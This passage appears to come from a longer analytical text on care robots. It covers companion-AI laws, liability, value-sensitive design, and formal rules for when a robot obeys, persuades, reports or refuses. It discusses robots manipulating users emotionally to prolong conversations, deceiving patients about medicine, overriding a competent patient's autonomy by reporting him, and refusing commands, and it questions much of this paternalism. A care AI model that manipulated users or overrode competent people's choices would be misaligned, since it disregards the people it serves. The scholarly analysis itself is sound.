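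A robot that tells Joan what the tablet is for and what might happen without it is persuading her. Suppose instead that a companion robot's software learns to sound heartbroken whenever its user is about to leave for her lunch club, because its maker rewards it for long conversations. The company doesn't have to intend harm, since a distorting effect is enough. But a regulator would still have to show that the harm was significant, and a few missed lunches probably wouldn't qualify, though a year of near-total isolation might.

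This condition leaves a large gap for care robots, whose manipulation is usually meant to help. If the robot tells Joan that her tablet is a vitamin, it deceives her, but the tablet is good for her, so the lie may not cause the significant harm needed for the ban to apply. Medical law is stricter, because a doctor who knowingly relied on that lie to treat a competent patient would be treating her without valid consent.

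Relatives are mostly outside the AI Act too. The duties it places on people who use AI do not cover purely personal, non-professional use, so a care home that set its robots to frighten residents into compliance could be liable under the Act, while a son who did the same at home would not be. The Act's preamble also allows lawful medical practice, such as physical rehabilitation, if it meets medical standards such as the patient's explicit consent. A robot physiotherapist can therefore push a consenting patient quite hard.

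### Companion laws in New York, California and China

Several governments have passed laws on AI companions, mainly in response to concerns about chatbots and suicide. The definitions in these laws are wide enough to include some care robots, although lawmakers did not write them with care robots in mind.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The definition makes no exception for physical devices. It would probably cover a tabletop robot that remembers a widow's husband and asks every morning how she is feeling, but not one that only announces pill times.

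Under AGORA's text of *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a company that provides an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any system that gives human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs across multiple interactions. It exempts stand-alone smart speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). A speaker running a chatty program like Robin could easily lose that exemption. FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may struggle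 to tell which products the law covers, because words such as "sustained" are open to interpretation. The company has to tell adult users that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would be misled, which seems unlikely with a plastic tabletop robot. Users can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them.

In September 2026 California added two laws for children. One, described in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans toys that contain companion chatbots until 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product for under-16s to play with, so the ban does not cover a robotic seal for care homes. But it uses the earlier law's definition of a companion chatbot, which is good evidence that the definition can cover software inside a physical object. The other, described in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), leaves the general duties towards adults in place.

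China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, intervene more in the relationship between user and service. They apply to services that simulate a person's character and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not encourage emotional dependency that damages a user's real relationships, or manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and give older users prominent safety warnings. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. Neither the New York nor the California law gives users an equivalent right.

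The Chinese rules also require the provider to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life is clearly in danger or a major financial loss is under way. Sorell and Draper would normally leave this to the user. The rule plainly covers a suicide threat, but it is less clear what a provider should do if a competent man tells his companion robot that he has stopped taking his heart medicine. Fines are highest, up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), when a violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results, so a cautious company will probably call his emergency contact.

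Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun expect physical robots to fall under several sets of rules at once. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) give the example of a companion robot with a lifelike face, made for older people, which raises issues of emotional influence, identity and physical safety. Under Article 31 of the Measures, a robot that provides health services must also satisfy the health authorities (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

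董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable, and want that standard to include users' mental condition. The Measures currently give special protection to a mentally sharp 85-year-old but not to a severely depressed 40-year-old.

### Who answers when a robot helps commit an offence

The school lesson plan on *Robot & Frank* includes the question of whether the robot is an accomplice. Under present law it is not, because a robot is not a legal person and cannot be prosecuted. In English criminal law it would count as a tool, and the people around it would be liable according to what they did and knew.

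Frank, the user, is the obvious defendant because he plans the burglaries and takes part in them. Using a robot does not make him less guilty. Dementia would excuse him only in an extreme case. The English insanity defence requires that a disease of the mind stopped him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong, and a man who hides jewels from the police presumably knows both. Lacking capacity for some decision under the Mental Capacity Act is a separate matter and would not acquit him.

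The robot's owner may be someone else, like Frank's son Hunter. Buying a robot that later helps with a burglary is not a crime in itself. To be an accomplice in England, Hunter would have to intend to assist or encourage the offence and know the facts that make it an offence. If he found the stolen book, realised what his father was planning next and charged the robot's battery to help, he could be guilty. New York, where the film is set, also has an offence of criminal facilitation. It can cover someone who provides the means for a serious crime, believing they are probably helping a person who intends to commit one.

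The robot's maker is harder to hold liable. Its programmers gave the robot a database of laws but did not instruct it to obey them. That is careless, but carelessness does not normally make someone an accomplice to burglary. Prosecutors would need evidence that people at the company knew of the intended crimes and meant to help. A burgled neighbour might sue the company for negligence, though English courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing.

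An operator runs the robot's service or controls the robot from a distance. Human operators of robots such as NEO will at first perform some tasks remotely. A remote worker who sees on the camera that a back door is a stranger's and still uses the robot to pick the lock is an ordinary burglar or accomplice. If the robot's software picks the lock while nobody is watching, the user may be the only guilty person. The robot's logs could help establish whether the worker or the software did it.

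A request for help with suicide is a more troubling case than burglary. Suicide is not a crime in England and Wales, but the Suicide Act 1961 makes it a crime to intentionally encourage or assist it. A competent man who asked his robot to help him die would commit no offence by asking, but a relative who told the robot to obey him might face up to 14 years in prison, and respect for the man's autonomy would not be a defence.

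None of this gives robots a general duty to refuse illegal orders. Some researchers have proposed letting users override a robot's legal objection, but the override would not change who is guilty. In China, 段 and colleagues write that the questions still without clear answers include who is responsible for harm from a robot's autonomous decisions and how people and machines should divide decision-making in care.

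### Product liability and machinery law

Product liability lets injured people claim against the maker without proving that it was careless. They must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their injury. Britain has had such a law since the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A new EU directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product and can hold makers liable for defects that arise from later updates or the system's own learning. In the United States, as 段 and colleagues report, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a case against the chatbot company Character.AI and let product liability claims about the app's design proceed.

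These laws may push makers towards paternalism. If a robot brings a man his fourth whisky and he falls, his family can at least argue that a safe robot would have refused, but if it refuses him whisky for ten years, he has no injury or property damage to claim for. A company that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore set low limits on what its robots will serve. The law of false imprisonment partly offsets this pressure, though it doesn't help a man who is refused a drink. An English court can award damages against someone who unlawfully locks a person in, even if that person comes to no other harm.

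Machinery law is mostly about physical danger. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive applies until 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces it. Under both, most machines need an emergency stop that halts the danger without creating another, which matters when a robot is lifting someone out of bed. The new regulation also requires machines whose behaviour evolves to stay within the task and movement space their makers defined, and it requires makers to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine.

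The AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, including a stop button or similar way to interrupt them. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the care home or hospital will appoint the overseers, so a resident who wants the robot to stop may still have to ask a member of staff.

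### Voluntary standards

Standards bodies publish more detailed advice, but companies can usually choose whether to follow it. If the European Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, EU regulators presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Buyers can also write a standard into a contract, and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful maker would do.

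ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people. It distinguishes a protective stop, which the robot's safety system can trigger when it detects a hazard, from an emergency stop, which a person triggers. A final draft of the second edition, which ISO lists as awaiting approval, extends the standard to service robots in general. According to ISS's *naSRPS EN ISO 13482*, a Serbian catalogue entry, the standard does not cover medical applications, so a robot that counts as a medical device needs other standards.

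In ISO 13482, "autonomy" means the robot's ability to work without human intervention. The standard requires makers to reduce the risk that the robot's wrong decisions will hurt someone. A robot could meet that requirement while ignoring every preference its user expressed, as long as it didn't hurt anyone.

The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016 and since revised, comes closer to addressing the user's autonomy. It recommends that designers look for ethical hazards as they would for physical ones such as sharp edges. Its examples include deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot. It also states that humans are the responsible agents and that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot. That last recommendation would help María, who needs to know whom to complain to. But BS 8611 is a guide, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

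## Value-sensitive design as a way to build care values into robots

A company that wants to follow BS 8611 still has to find out which values its robot might threaten and what to change in it. The best-known method for this is value-sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, at first for ordinary computer systems. They argue that a technology is not neutral even before anyone uses it, because its features make some actions easier than others. They define a value as anything that a person or group considers important in life.

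*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (Umbrello et al., 2021) describes three investigations that designers repeat as a project develops. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify everyone the technology will affect, define the values at stake and look for likely trade-offs. In the empirical investigation, they study how those people live and what they think, for example through interviews. In the technical investigation, they work out which features of the machine support or obstruct those values.

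All three investigations could have helped the designers of a robot that announces a laxative in front of guests. The conceptual investigation would cover the guests as well as the user, and would show that the user's privacy may conflict with her health. Interviews might reveal that she doesn't mind her daughter hearing about the laxative but would hate her bridge partners to know. Engineers would then have to check whether the robot can tell the daughter from the bridge partners.

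Designers can turn a value into something an engineer can build by using a values hierarchy, which the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. Its three levels are values, norms and design requirements. If the value is privacy, one norm might be that the robot should not reveal health information to visitors. A matching design requirement might be that it sends reminders silently to a wristband whenever it hears a second voice. Engineers can also use the hierarchy to trace a feature such as the wristband back to the value it serves.

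### Van Wynsberghe's care-centred version

Value-sensitive design does not commit designers to any ethical theory. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that designers cannot distinguish moral values from mere preferences without such a theory. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe responded by drawing the values in her method from care ethics, which starts from people's relationships and responsibilities instead of general duties or total consequences. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) calls her method arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots.

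Van Wynsberghe's values come from the American political theorist Joan Tronto, who divided care into four stages in *Moral Boundaries* (1993) and matched each stage with a moral element. Suppose a woman in a nursing home is thirsty. A nurse notices (attentiveness), accepts that it is her job to help (responsibility), and holds a cup so that the woman can drink without choking (competence). The care is incomplete until the nurse sees how the woman responds (responsiveness), since she may have wanted tea. Van Wynsberghe calls this fourth element "reciprocity" instead, which Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) attribute in *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* to her emphasis on interaction between the two people.

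In *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (2016), van Wynsberghe sets out six steps:

1. Visit the place where the care happens and describe the practice before the robot arrives.
2. Work out how the four elements appear in that practice, and who has which role and responsibility.
3. Describe the robot, including what it can do, what it looks like and how much human input it needs.
4. Describe the same practice with the robot in it, by observation if possible and otherwise by imagining its intended use.
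5. Compare the two descriptions.
6. Recommend changes to the design, to how people use the robot, or to policy.

The first description has to show the practice as it is, including its faults. Otherwise designers would compare the robot with an ideal nurse who is never tired or rushed, and might miss places where a robot could improve care.

### Lifting a nursing-home resident

Van Wynsberghe's slides, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, describe a nurse who already uses a mechanical lift to move a resident from bed to chair. The lift is competent in the physical sense, because it raises the resident at a suitable angle and speed. But the nurse does not touch the resident, and they can hardly make eye contact while the resident hangs high in the air and the nurse watches the remote control. The nurse still decides when the lift is complete, because the machine cannot detect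 this.

She then considers two robots. RI-MAN, from the Riken institute in Japan, lifts people autonomously and replaces the nurse, so it takes over all four elements and the resident loses human contact. HAL, an exoskeleton made by Cyberdyne, is a powered frame that the nurse wears and that carries some of the weight. The nurse and HAL share competence and responsibility, while attentiveness and reciprocity remain between the nurse and the resident.

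Van Wynsberghe concludes that HAL is ethically sound in hospitals and nursing homes. Her main reason is that intimate tasks such as lifting and bathing build trust, and that residents who trust their carers are more honest about their symptoms and more willing to take their medicine. She suggests the answer might be different for RI-MAN in a private home. Umbrello and colleagues explain that carers and the people they look after at home usually trust each other already, so privacy and safety may matter more there than human contact.

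The comparison shows that the existing lift already does some of the damage people fear from robots. HAL might bring the nurse closer to the resident than she is with the lift. There is also some evidence that lifting is a social activity. Hornecker, Bischof and colleagues (2020), in *The Interactive Enactment of Care Technologies and its Implications for Human-Robot-Interaction*, observed lifting devices in use and found that the staff's talk and touch, and the residents' cooperation, were part of the lifting.

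However, van Wynsberghe does not test whether residents lifted by a robot would be less honest with their nurses. Her example also leaves out what the resident wants. A woman who finds being handled humiliating might get on better with her nurse if a machine lifted her.

### Needs, wants and a glass of beer

Van Wynsberghe restricts her method to care practices, which she says must respond to needs, meaning things a person cannot survive or be well without. People need water but only want beer, so a robot bartender is not part of a care practice. This distinction could make the method paternalistic from the start, because none of Tronto's four elements directly requires designers to respect wants, such as that of the man who asks his robot for a whisky.

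Van Wynsberghe doesn't choose a theory of wellbeing, and she accepts that entertainment or sex can be a need if it qualifies as one under a person's preferred theory. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, the whisky may be a need after all. But then designers must settle on a theory of wellbeing before they can use the method, and the method gives no criteria for choosing one.

A care practice must also be reciprocal, meaning that the person receiving care takes part intentionally. A cow that walks up to a milking robot meets this condition, but a person in a coma does not. Van Wynsberghe nevertheless insists that such people deserve care. It is therefore unclear how designers should apply the method to residents with very advanced dementia, who are among the people least able to object to a badly designed robot.

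### The nature-of-activities test

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) addresses the case of a resident who would rather have the robot. It distinguishes goal-directed activities, which people do for an outside result, from practice-oriented activities, which they do largely for the activity itself. Surgery is mostly goal-directed because its purpose is to make the patient better. Meeting friends for a drink is practice-oriented because people usually do it for more than the drink. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argue that a robot may take over the goal-directed part of a care activity if it does not also take over a role that belongs to the practice-oriented part.

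Lifting fits both descriptions. One resident may see it only as a way to get to the toilet, and another as a rare moment of human contact. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both views legitimate, so they would rather let older people decide for themselves. This makes room for autonomy, which is not one of Tronto's four elements. They allow less choice in nursing homes, where staff have to work with complex rules and procedures. They also warn that once an institution has bought robots, economic pressure may lead it to use them on everyone, so residents who want a human carer need protection.

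Sometimes designers can physically separate the two parts of an activity. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine to test it for toxins from chemotherapy. The toxins can pass through skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a hypothetical "wee-bot" that would collect the sample from the toilet. A nurse would have to confirm her presence before the robot went in, and it would report back to her afterwards. She would then send the robot to the laboratory or have it analyse the sample itself. The robot would do the dangerous part of the job, while the nurse would still see the child and remain responsible for the result.

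A medicine reminder is harder to divide up. Getting Joan to swallow her blood-pressure tablet seems goal-directed, but when she refuses it because it makes her dizzy, the important part is the conversation about why. Nobody can predict which mornings she will refuse. Van Wynsberghe raised the problem of refused medicine in the University of Twente's *Designing robots with care* (2012), when robots could not talk a patient into taking it. A robot with a language model can try, so its designers now have to decide whether it should try to persuade her.

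### Adding values for AI

Umbrello and colleagues think care ethics is too narrow for robots that run on AI, because these robots also involve companies and whole health systems. They therefore use three sources of values. The first is the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health at all ages, which a design should promote as far as possible. The second is four principles from a European Commission expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The third is the values of the people in the particular setting.

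Every acceptable design must satisfy the four principles. Umbrello and colleagues make them more concrete by using seven norms for socially beneficial AI from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues. One norm is that a system should fit its interventions to the person who receives them. Designers turn the norms into requirements, build a prototype and test it in small steps, from the laboratory to the outside world. If a new problem appears, they repeat the cycle.

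This differs from van Wynsberghe's method because it gives some values priority over others. A robot may promote its user's health only within the limits set by respect for her autonomy. But preventing harm is also a limit, and the two limits conflict when a competent woman refuses to use her walking frame. Umbrello and colleagues do not say which should take priority.

Their example is PHAROS 2.0, a robot that recommends exercises to older people at home, watches how they do them and reports to medical staff. Under the heading of autonomy, they mention a new version that uses more information about the user to recommend a batch of exercises instead of one. That makes the workout more personal, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do, or tell the medical staff, if the user doesn't feel like exercising at all.

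### From values to code in a hospital corridor

In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (2026), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Nicolas Landuyt argues that van Wynsberghe's six steps leave out the work of turning a value such as attentiveness into software. The steps go straight from describing the robot to evaluating it in use, with none for the months of coding, simulation and prototyping in between. According to Landuyt, engineers usually want to build ethical machines but lack the tools to translate values into technical choices.

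Landuyt worked inside a robotics company on software for Tiago, a wheeled robot made by PAL and meant to carry supplies through hospital corridors. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood the same care values differently. Landuyt drew up a version of the values hierarchy to connect the two understandings. For example, it translated responsiveness into smooth movement, which engineers can measure as low jerk, meaning that the robot's acceleration changes slowly.

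Landuyt also found that navigation software contains value judgements in its numerical settings. In an invented example, the software gives each route one penalty point per second, plus some points for passing too close to a person, and picks the route with the lowest total. Squeezing past a woman with a walking frame takes 10 seconds, and waiting for her takes 14. If the penalty for crowding her is 3 points, squeezing past totals 13 and the robot does it. If the penalty is 5, the total is 15 and the robot waits. An engineer who chooses 3 because the robot then delivers faster has decided how much the woman's comfort is worth, perhaps without noticing. Landuyt wants engineers to record such choices as ethical decisions.

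Twenty care receivers, caregivers and managers who evaluated a robot's behaviour judged identical movements differently depending on the care setting. Landuyt suggests that an efficient robot might seem competent in a hospital but rude in a care home. If a manufacturer sells both the same configuration, the robot is therefore likely to break the social norms of one of them.

The participating engineers said the new tools helped them organise what they already knew, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one case study at one company. Jerk is also only a rough proxy for responsiveness, since a robot can move smoothly past someone who is calling for help. A corridor is an easy place to start because the robot only has to avoid bothering people and has no welfare goal for them that they might reject.

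### Whose values count, and who ranks them

Yuan and colleagues write that the care-centred method has had limited use in empirical research, perhaps because designers find it hard to predict how a robot will affect a care setting. Older people and carers can take part in the design, but they often know too little about robots to predict these effects either. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed the method. Landuyt's thesis helps to fill this gap, but nobody has yet shown that robots designed this way treat people better than other robots do.

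One objection to value-sensitive design is that it lists values without ranking them. Designers can use a technique called value dams and flows, in which they drop a feature if even a few people strongly object to it. This can work for a bathroom camera, which most users can do without, but it works badly for fall alerts, because María strongly objects to having them and her son Matthew would strongly object to leaving them out. Van Wynsberghe's version has the same difficulty. If a carer notices through attentiveness that a woman needs exercise and learns through reciprocity that she doesn't want any, someone still has to decide what to do. Van Wynsberghe accepts this, and describes her framework as a starting point from which people must weigh consequences and duties.

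Critics also ask whose values count. Designers can learn from interviews what residents, relatives and nurses care about, but not whose wishes should come first, and they may overlook the values of people they forgot to interview. A company that pays for the research also has an interest in the answer. Tronto's elements give designers a firmer basis, but they describe good carers, so they help more in judging how well a robot looks after María than in deciding whether she has to have one.

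A third objection is that designers fix values in advance although people's needs change. Van Wynsberghe stresses that needs differ between people and can change from one minute to the next. She quotes Tronto's warning that institutions which treat needs as fixed are likely to do harm. A robot that keeps the same settings every day risks the same harm. Some values may appear only once people live with the robot. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives dependency as an example of a concern that emerges during use and changes over time, so interviews before the robot arrives could easily miss it.

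### Trading values off while the robot runs

Poulsen and Burmeister (2019), in *Overcoming carer shortages with care robots*, propose that the robot itself should make some of these trade-offs during care. Designers would permanently build in what they call intrinsic values, such as safety and wellbeing. The user would rank other values, such as privacy, independence and social connectedness, and the robot would consult this ranking before acting. The robot would keep it up to date by asking the user or a guardian, listening to what they say, consulting other carers and checking its own conclusions.

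In one scenario, a person in a nursing home has overslept and missed a dose of medicine. The robot is outside the bedroom door and has not detected that the person is only partly dressed. If privacy comes first on the robot's list of values, it knocks. If independence comes first, it knocks again and does not call a human carer. If social connectedness comes first and privacy is near the bottom, it lets itself in and gives the reminder.

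Poulsen and Burmeister first showed their ideas to four experts: a nurse, a roboticist, a computer ethicist and a computer scientist. Three thought the robot would be sensitive to values. The computer scientist warned that it could become "insufferable" if it kept checking what the user wanted. An early version persuaded people to take their medicine, partly by bringing it to their mouths. The ethicist suggested the robot could block the television instead, while the nurse said threats and intimidation would be unacceptable from a human carer. Poulsen and Burmeister removed the direct persuasion before the next stage.

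That stage was an online survey in 2017, which 102 people started and 50 finished. When the robot put privacy first, 45 of the 50 said it had respected how they wanted to be treated. When it put social connectedness first and walked in, 38 said the same. But in another scenario, only 20 approved when it put dignity first, and 25 did not. A robot may not be able to work out what someone would find undignified just from the fact that they value dignity most.

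Many respondents liked the idea of a robot that adapts to them, but Poulsen and Burmeister did not build one, so the results don't show whether it would work. The respondents imagined themselves as elderly patients, and only 12 of those who finished the survey were aged 50 to 79. The survey also didn't include a robot with fixed settings for comparison, so some respondents may have approved of the robot's knocking rather than its ability to adapt.

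Better data would not solve the problems with ranking values in the bedroom scenario. A general ranking is a poor guide to a particular moment, because a woman who loves unexpected visitors may still not want one while she is half dressed. The ranking also affects only how the robot pursues its welfare goal. Whichever value comes first, the robot goes to the room about the medicine, and no version of the scenario includes the person telling it to leave and the robot obeying. Because autonomy and consent are themselves ranked, a user could lose much of her say over what the robot does next if she or her guardian ranks them low.

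The survey also exposed a conflict within the proposal. Of the people who finished it, 66% said they would need to understand how the robot makes decisions before they trusted it, and 82% wanted to be able to change how it makes them. But Poulsen and Burmeister want the robot to run on a computer model of consciousness, and they admit that patients probably could not examine or change its ethical reasoning. A robot that followed strict rules could show those rules to its users, but they reject that option because they think good care has to be worked out case by case.

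## Formal rules for when a robot should obey, persuade or refuse

Poulsen and Burmeister rejected strict rules for care robots. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think rules can work if they come from particular cases. If ethicists agree about enough cases, a computer can extract a rule from their answers. A robot can then apply the rule to new cases and show it to anyone who asks why it acted.

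In *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 Scientific American article, the Andersons described their first attempt. They had programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran, to remind a patient to take medicine, and they believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They hoped to build a fuller version called EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot", which would make rounds in an assisted-living facility.

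### Scoring a missed tablet

The reminder robot has three duties: to ensure that the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons call these prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that hold unless a weightier one overrides them. They assume that the patient is a competent adult.

A single duty to prevent harm would be simpler but would work badly. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* points out that a robot would break this law by letting an older person go for a steep walk, even if they had sensibly decided that it was worth the risk of a fall.

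Before the reminder robot starts, an overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur or the good to be lost. The robot uses this information to update its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once its rule favours doing so over staying quiet, and emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit. Reminding too often or reporting too soon counts against autonomy.

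Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give the scales. Each possible action gets a score from −1 to +1 for preventing harm, from −2 to +2 for benefit and from −1 to +1 for autonomy. A positive score means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative score means that it violates it. To decide whether to notify someone, the robot takes its scores for notifying and subtracts its scores for not notifying. Notifying is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

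- the harm difference is at least 1;
- the benefit difference is at least 3;
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference is at least −3 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

Suppose a resident called Arthur is due a painkiller at 10:00, but he is having a conversation and says he will take it later. The scores below are invented, but the thresholds are the Andersons'.

| Time | What happens without the tablet | Harm difference | Benefit difference | Autonomy difference | Robot's choice |
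|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Arthur is slightly less comfortable | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Wait |
| 11:00 | Arthur will soon be in pain | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | Notify a nurse |

At 10:00 none of the conditions holds, because the harm and benefit differences are too small for the first two and the autonomy difference of −2 is too low for the third. At 11:00 the harm difference meets the first condition, so the robot notifies a nurse. The Andersons' scenario for EthEl is similar. The robot accepts a resident's first postponement, reminds him again when a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain, and explains why he should not wait any longer. If he still ignores the reminder, the robot tells a nurse, who has to decide what to do.

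The first condition doesn't mention autonomy. Once the harm difference reaches 1, or the benefit is large enough, the robot will report the patient however strongly he objects. Since the Andersons assume that the patient is competent, this can be hard paternalism. The rule would be bad for Joan, who refuses her blood-pressure tablet because it makes her dizzy. Her doctor can enter the stroke that the tablet might prevent, but the inputs don't include dizziness or Joan's reasons. If she kept refusing, the robot would probably report her eventually.

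A report might still help Joan if it led her doctor to change the prescription. But the doctor's estimates of harm and benefit largely determine when the robot overrides Joan's wish for privacy, and she can't enter her own.

### Learning the rule from ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that derives the thresholds from cases in which an ethicist has said which of two actions is better. A simplified example with only two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy, shows how the program works.

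In the first case, a patient who refuses his medicine will come to harm, and the ethicist prefers to notify someone. Notifying scores 2 better on harm and 2 worse on autonomy, so the right choice has differences of (2, −2) and the wrong choice has (−2, 2). The program starts with both thresholds at −2, so every choice passes. It then raises them until the wrong choice fails, which happens when the harm threshold reaches −1.

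In a second, invented case, the patient is chatting and a delay would do no harm, so the ethicist prefers not to notify anyone. The right choice has differences of (0, 2) and the wrong choice has (0, −2). The wrong choice passes the existing rule, so the program raises the autonomy threshold to −1. The new threshold excludes the right choice in the first case, so the program adds an alternative condition. An action is now preferable if it does at least 1 better on harm, or if it does no more than 1 worse on either duty. Apart from the benefit scores, these are the first and third conditions that the robot applied to Arthur.

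This method is good at exposing disagreements. If an ethicist gives opposite answers in two cases with identical scores, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then correct one answer, add a duty or use a finer scale.

To test the learned rules, the Andersons gave 28 dilemmas to five ethicists, who agreed with the program on 123 of their 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were training cases, so the overall agreement rate is limited evidence of how well the program handles new cases. Still, a majority of the ethicists agreed with the program on each dilemma.

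The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about, and they expect robots to be used less for this kind of decision than for medication reminders. But a second reminder is also an attempt to change someone's mind, so giving reminders is hard to separate from making this kind of decision.

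The Andersons later added duties such as keeping commitments and preventing long periods of immobility. A robot with these duties could warn someone who had not moved for a long time, and notify staff if they ignored the warning. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) tried the approach in simulation and on a real robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects to relying on ethicists at all, because they disagree about fundamental questions much more than experts in other fields do and don't obviously know better than the people receiving care. Misselhorn also finds the three duties too crude, because they leave out privacy and dignity and do not separate physical health from mental wellbeing. A further objection is that the same rule applies to everyone, whatever they care about.

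Misselhorn would instead ask older people which values matter to them in care and then, like Poulsen and Burmeister, let each robot learn how its user ranks them. During a training phase, the robot would ask what it should do in different scenarios, such as when the user has not moved for a while. A man who is afraid of lying undiscovered on the floor might want frequent checks, while one who values autonomy more might want the robot to leave him alone. Some older people ask for very little because they feel useless to society, and Misselhorn suggests discussing such feelings in interviews and focus groups instead of letting experts decide for them.

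*Machine ethics in care* examines a related proposal to design care robots as "moral avatars" of their users. This would clearly improve on the Andersons' rule for a user who only wants to be left alone after lunch, but a perfect moral avatar of Frank, the retired burglar in *Robot & Frank*, would help him steal.

### Five tests for a command

The Andersons' rule chooses among things that the robot could do on its own initiative. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, considered what it should do when someone gives it a command. In 2015 they proposed five tests, which Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, summarise:

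1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
2. Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it?
3. Priority and timing: can the robot do it right now?
4. Social role: does the robot's role oblige it to do it?
5. Permissibility: would doing it violate any normative principle?

A robot that applies the tests in order can say which one the command failed, so the person may be able to fix the problem. In one of Briggs and Scheutz's demonstrations, a Nao robot standing on a table refused to walk over the edge because it would fall. When the person promised to catch it, it walked.

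Frank's proposal to burgle the library passes the first three tests, since the robot can pick locks and has no other task that evening. The fourth depends on whom the robot works for. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, use Frank's robot as an example when they ask whether a robot acts for the person in front of it, for the relatives or medical provider who bought it, or for the wider community.

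Arnold and Scheutz also describe a therapeutic vehicle that stops young patients from steering into obstacles. The vehicle overrides what a child wants in the moment, but it helps the child learn to steer, and the child can understand how it works. Overriding a child in this way is much easier to justify than having a robot secretly follow a son's instructions.

The fifth test would stop the burglary only if somebody had given the robot a norm against theft. Frank's robot has none, so the burglary might pass. The test is also hard to apply when norms conflict, as they may when a man with diabetes asks for cake. The designers then have to decide which norms matter more.

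### Which refusals a user may override

Slavkovik and colleagues also ask when a user may make a robot obey after it has refused. They argue that a robot should always give its reasons for refusing, and that people should have the last word in at least some situations. Their robot would check whether a command is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it violates norms, and finally whether it would interfere with more important work. The user's power to override a refusal depends on the robot's reason for it.

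| Robot's reason for refusing | May the user override the refusal? |
|---|---|
| It cannot do the task | No |
| The task is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| The task is unsafe for the environment, including other people | No |
| The task is unsafe for the robot | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical | Yes |
| The task is antisocial | Yes |
| The task is illegal | Yes |
| The task is inefficient, or another task matters more | In an emergency |

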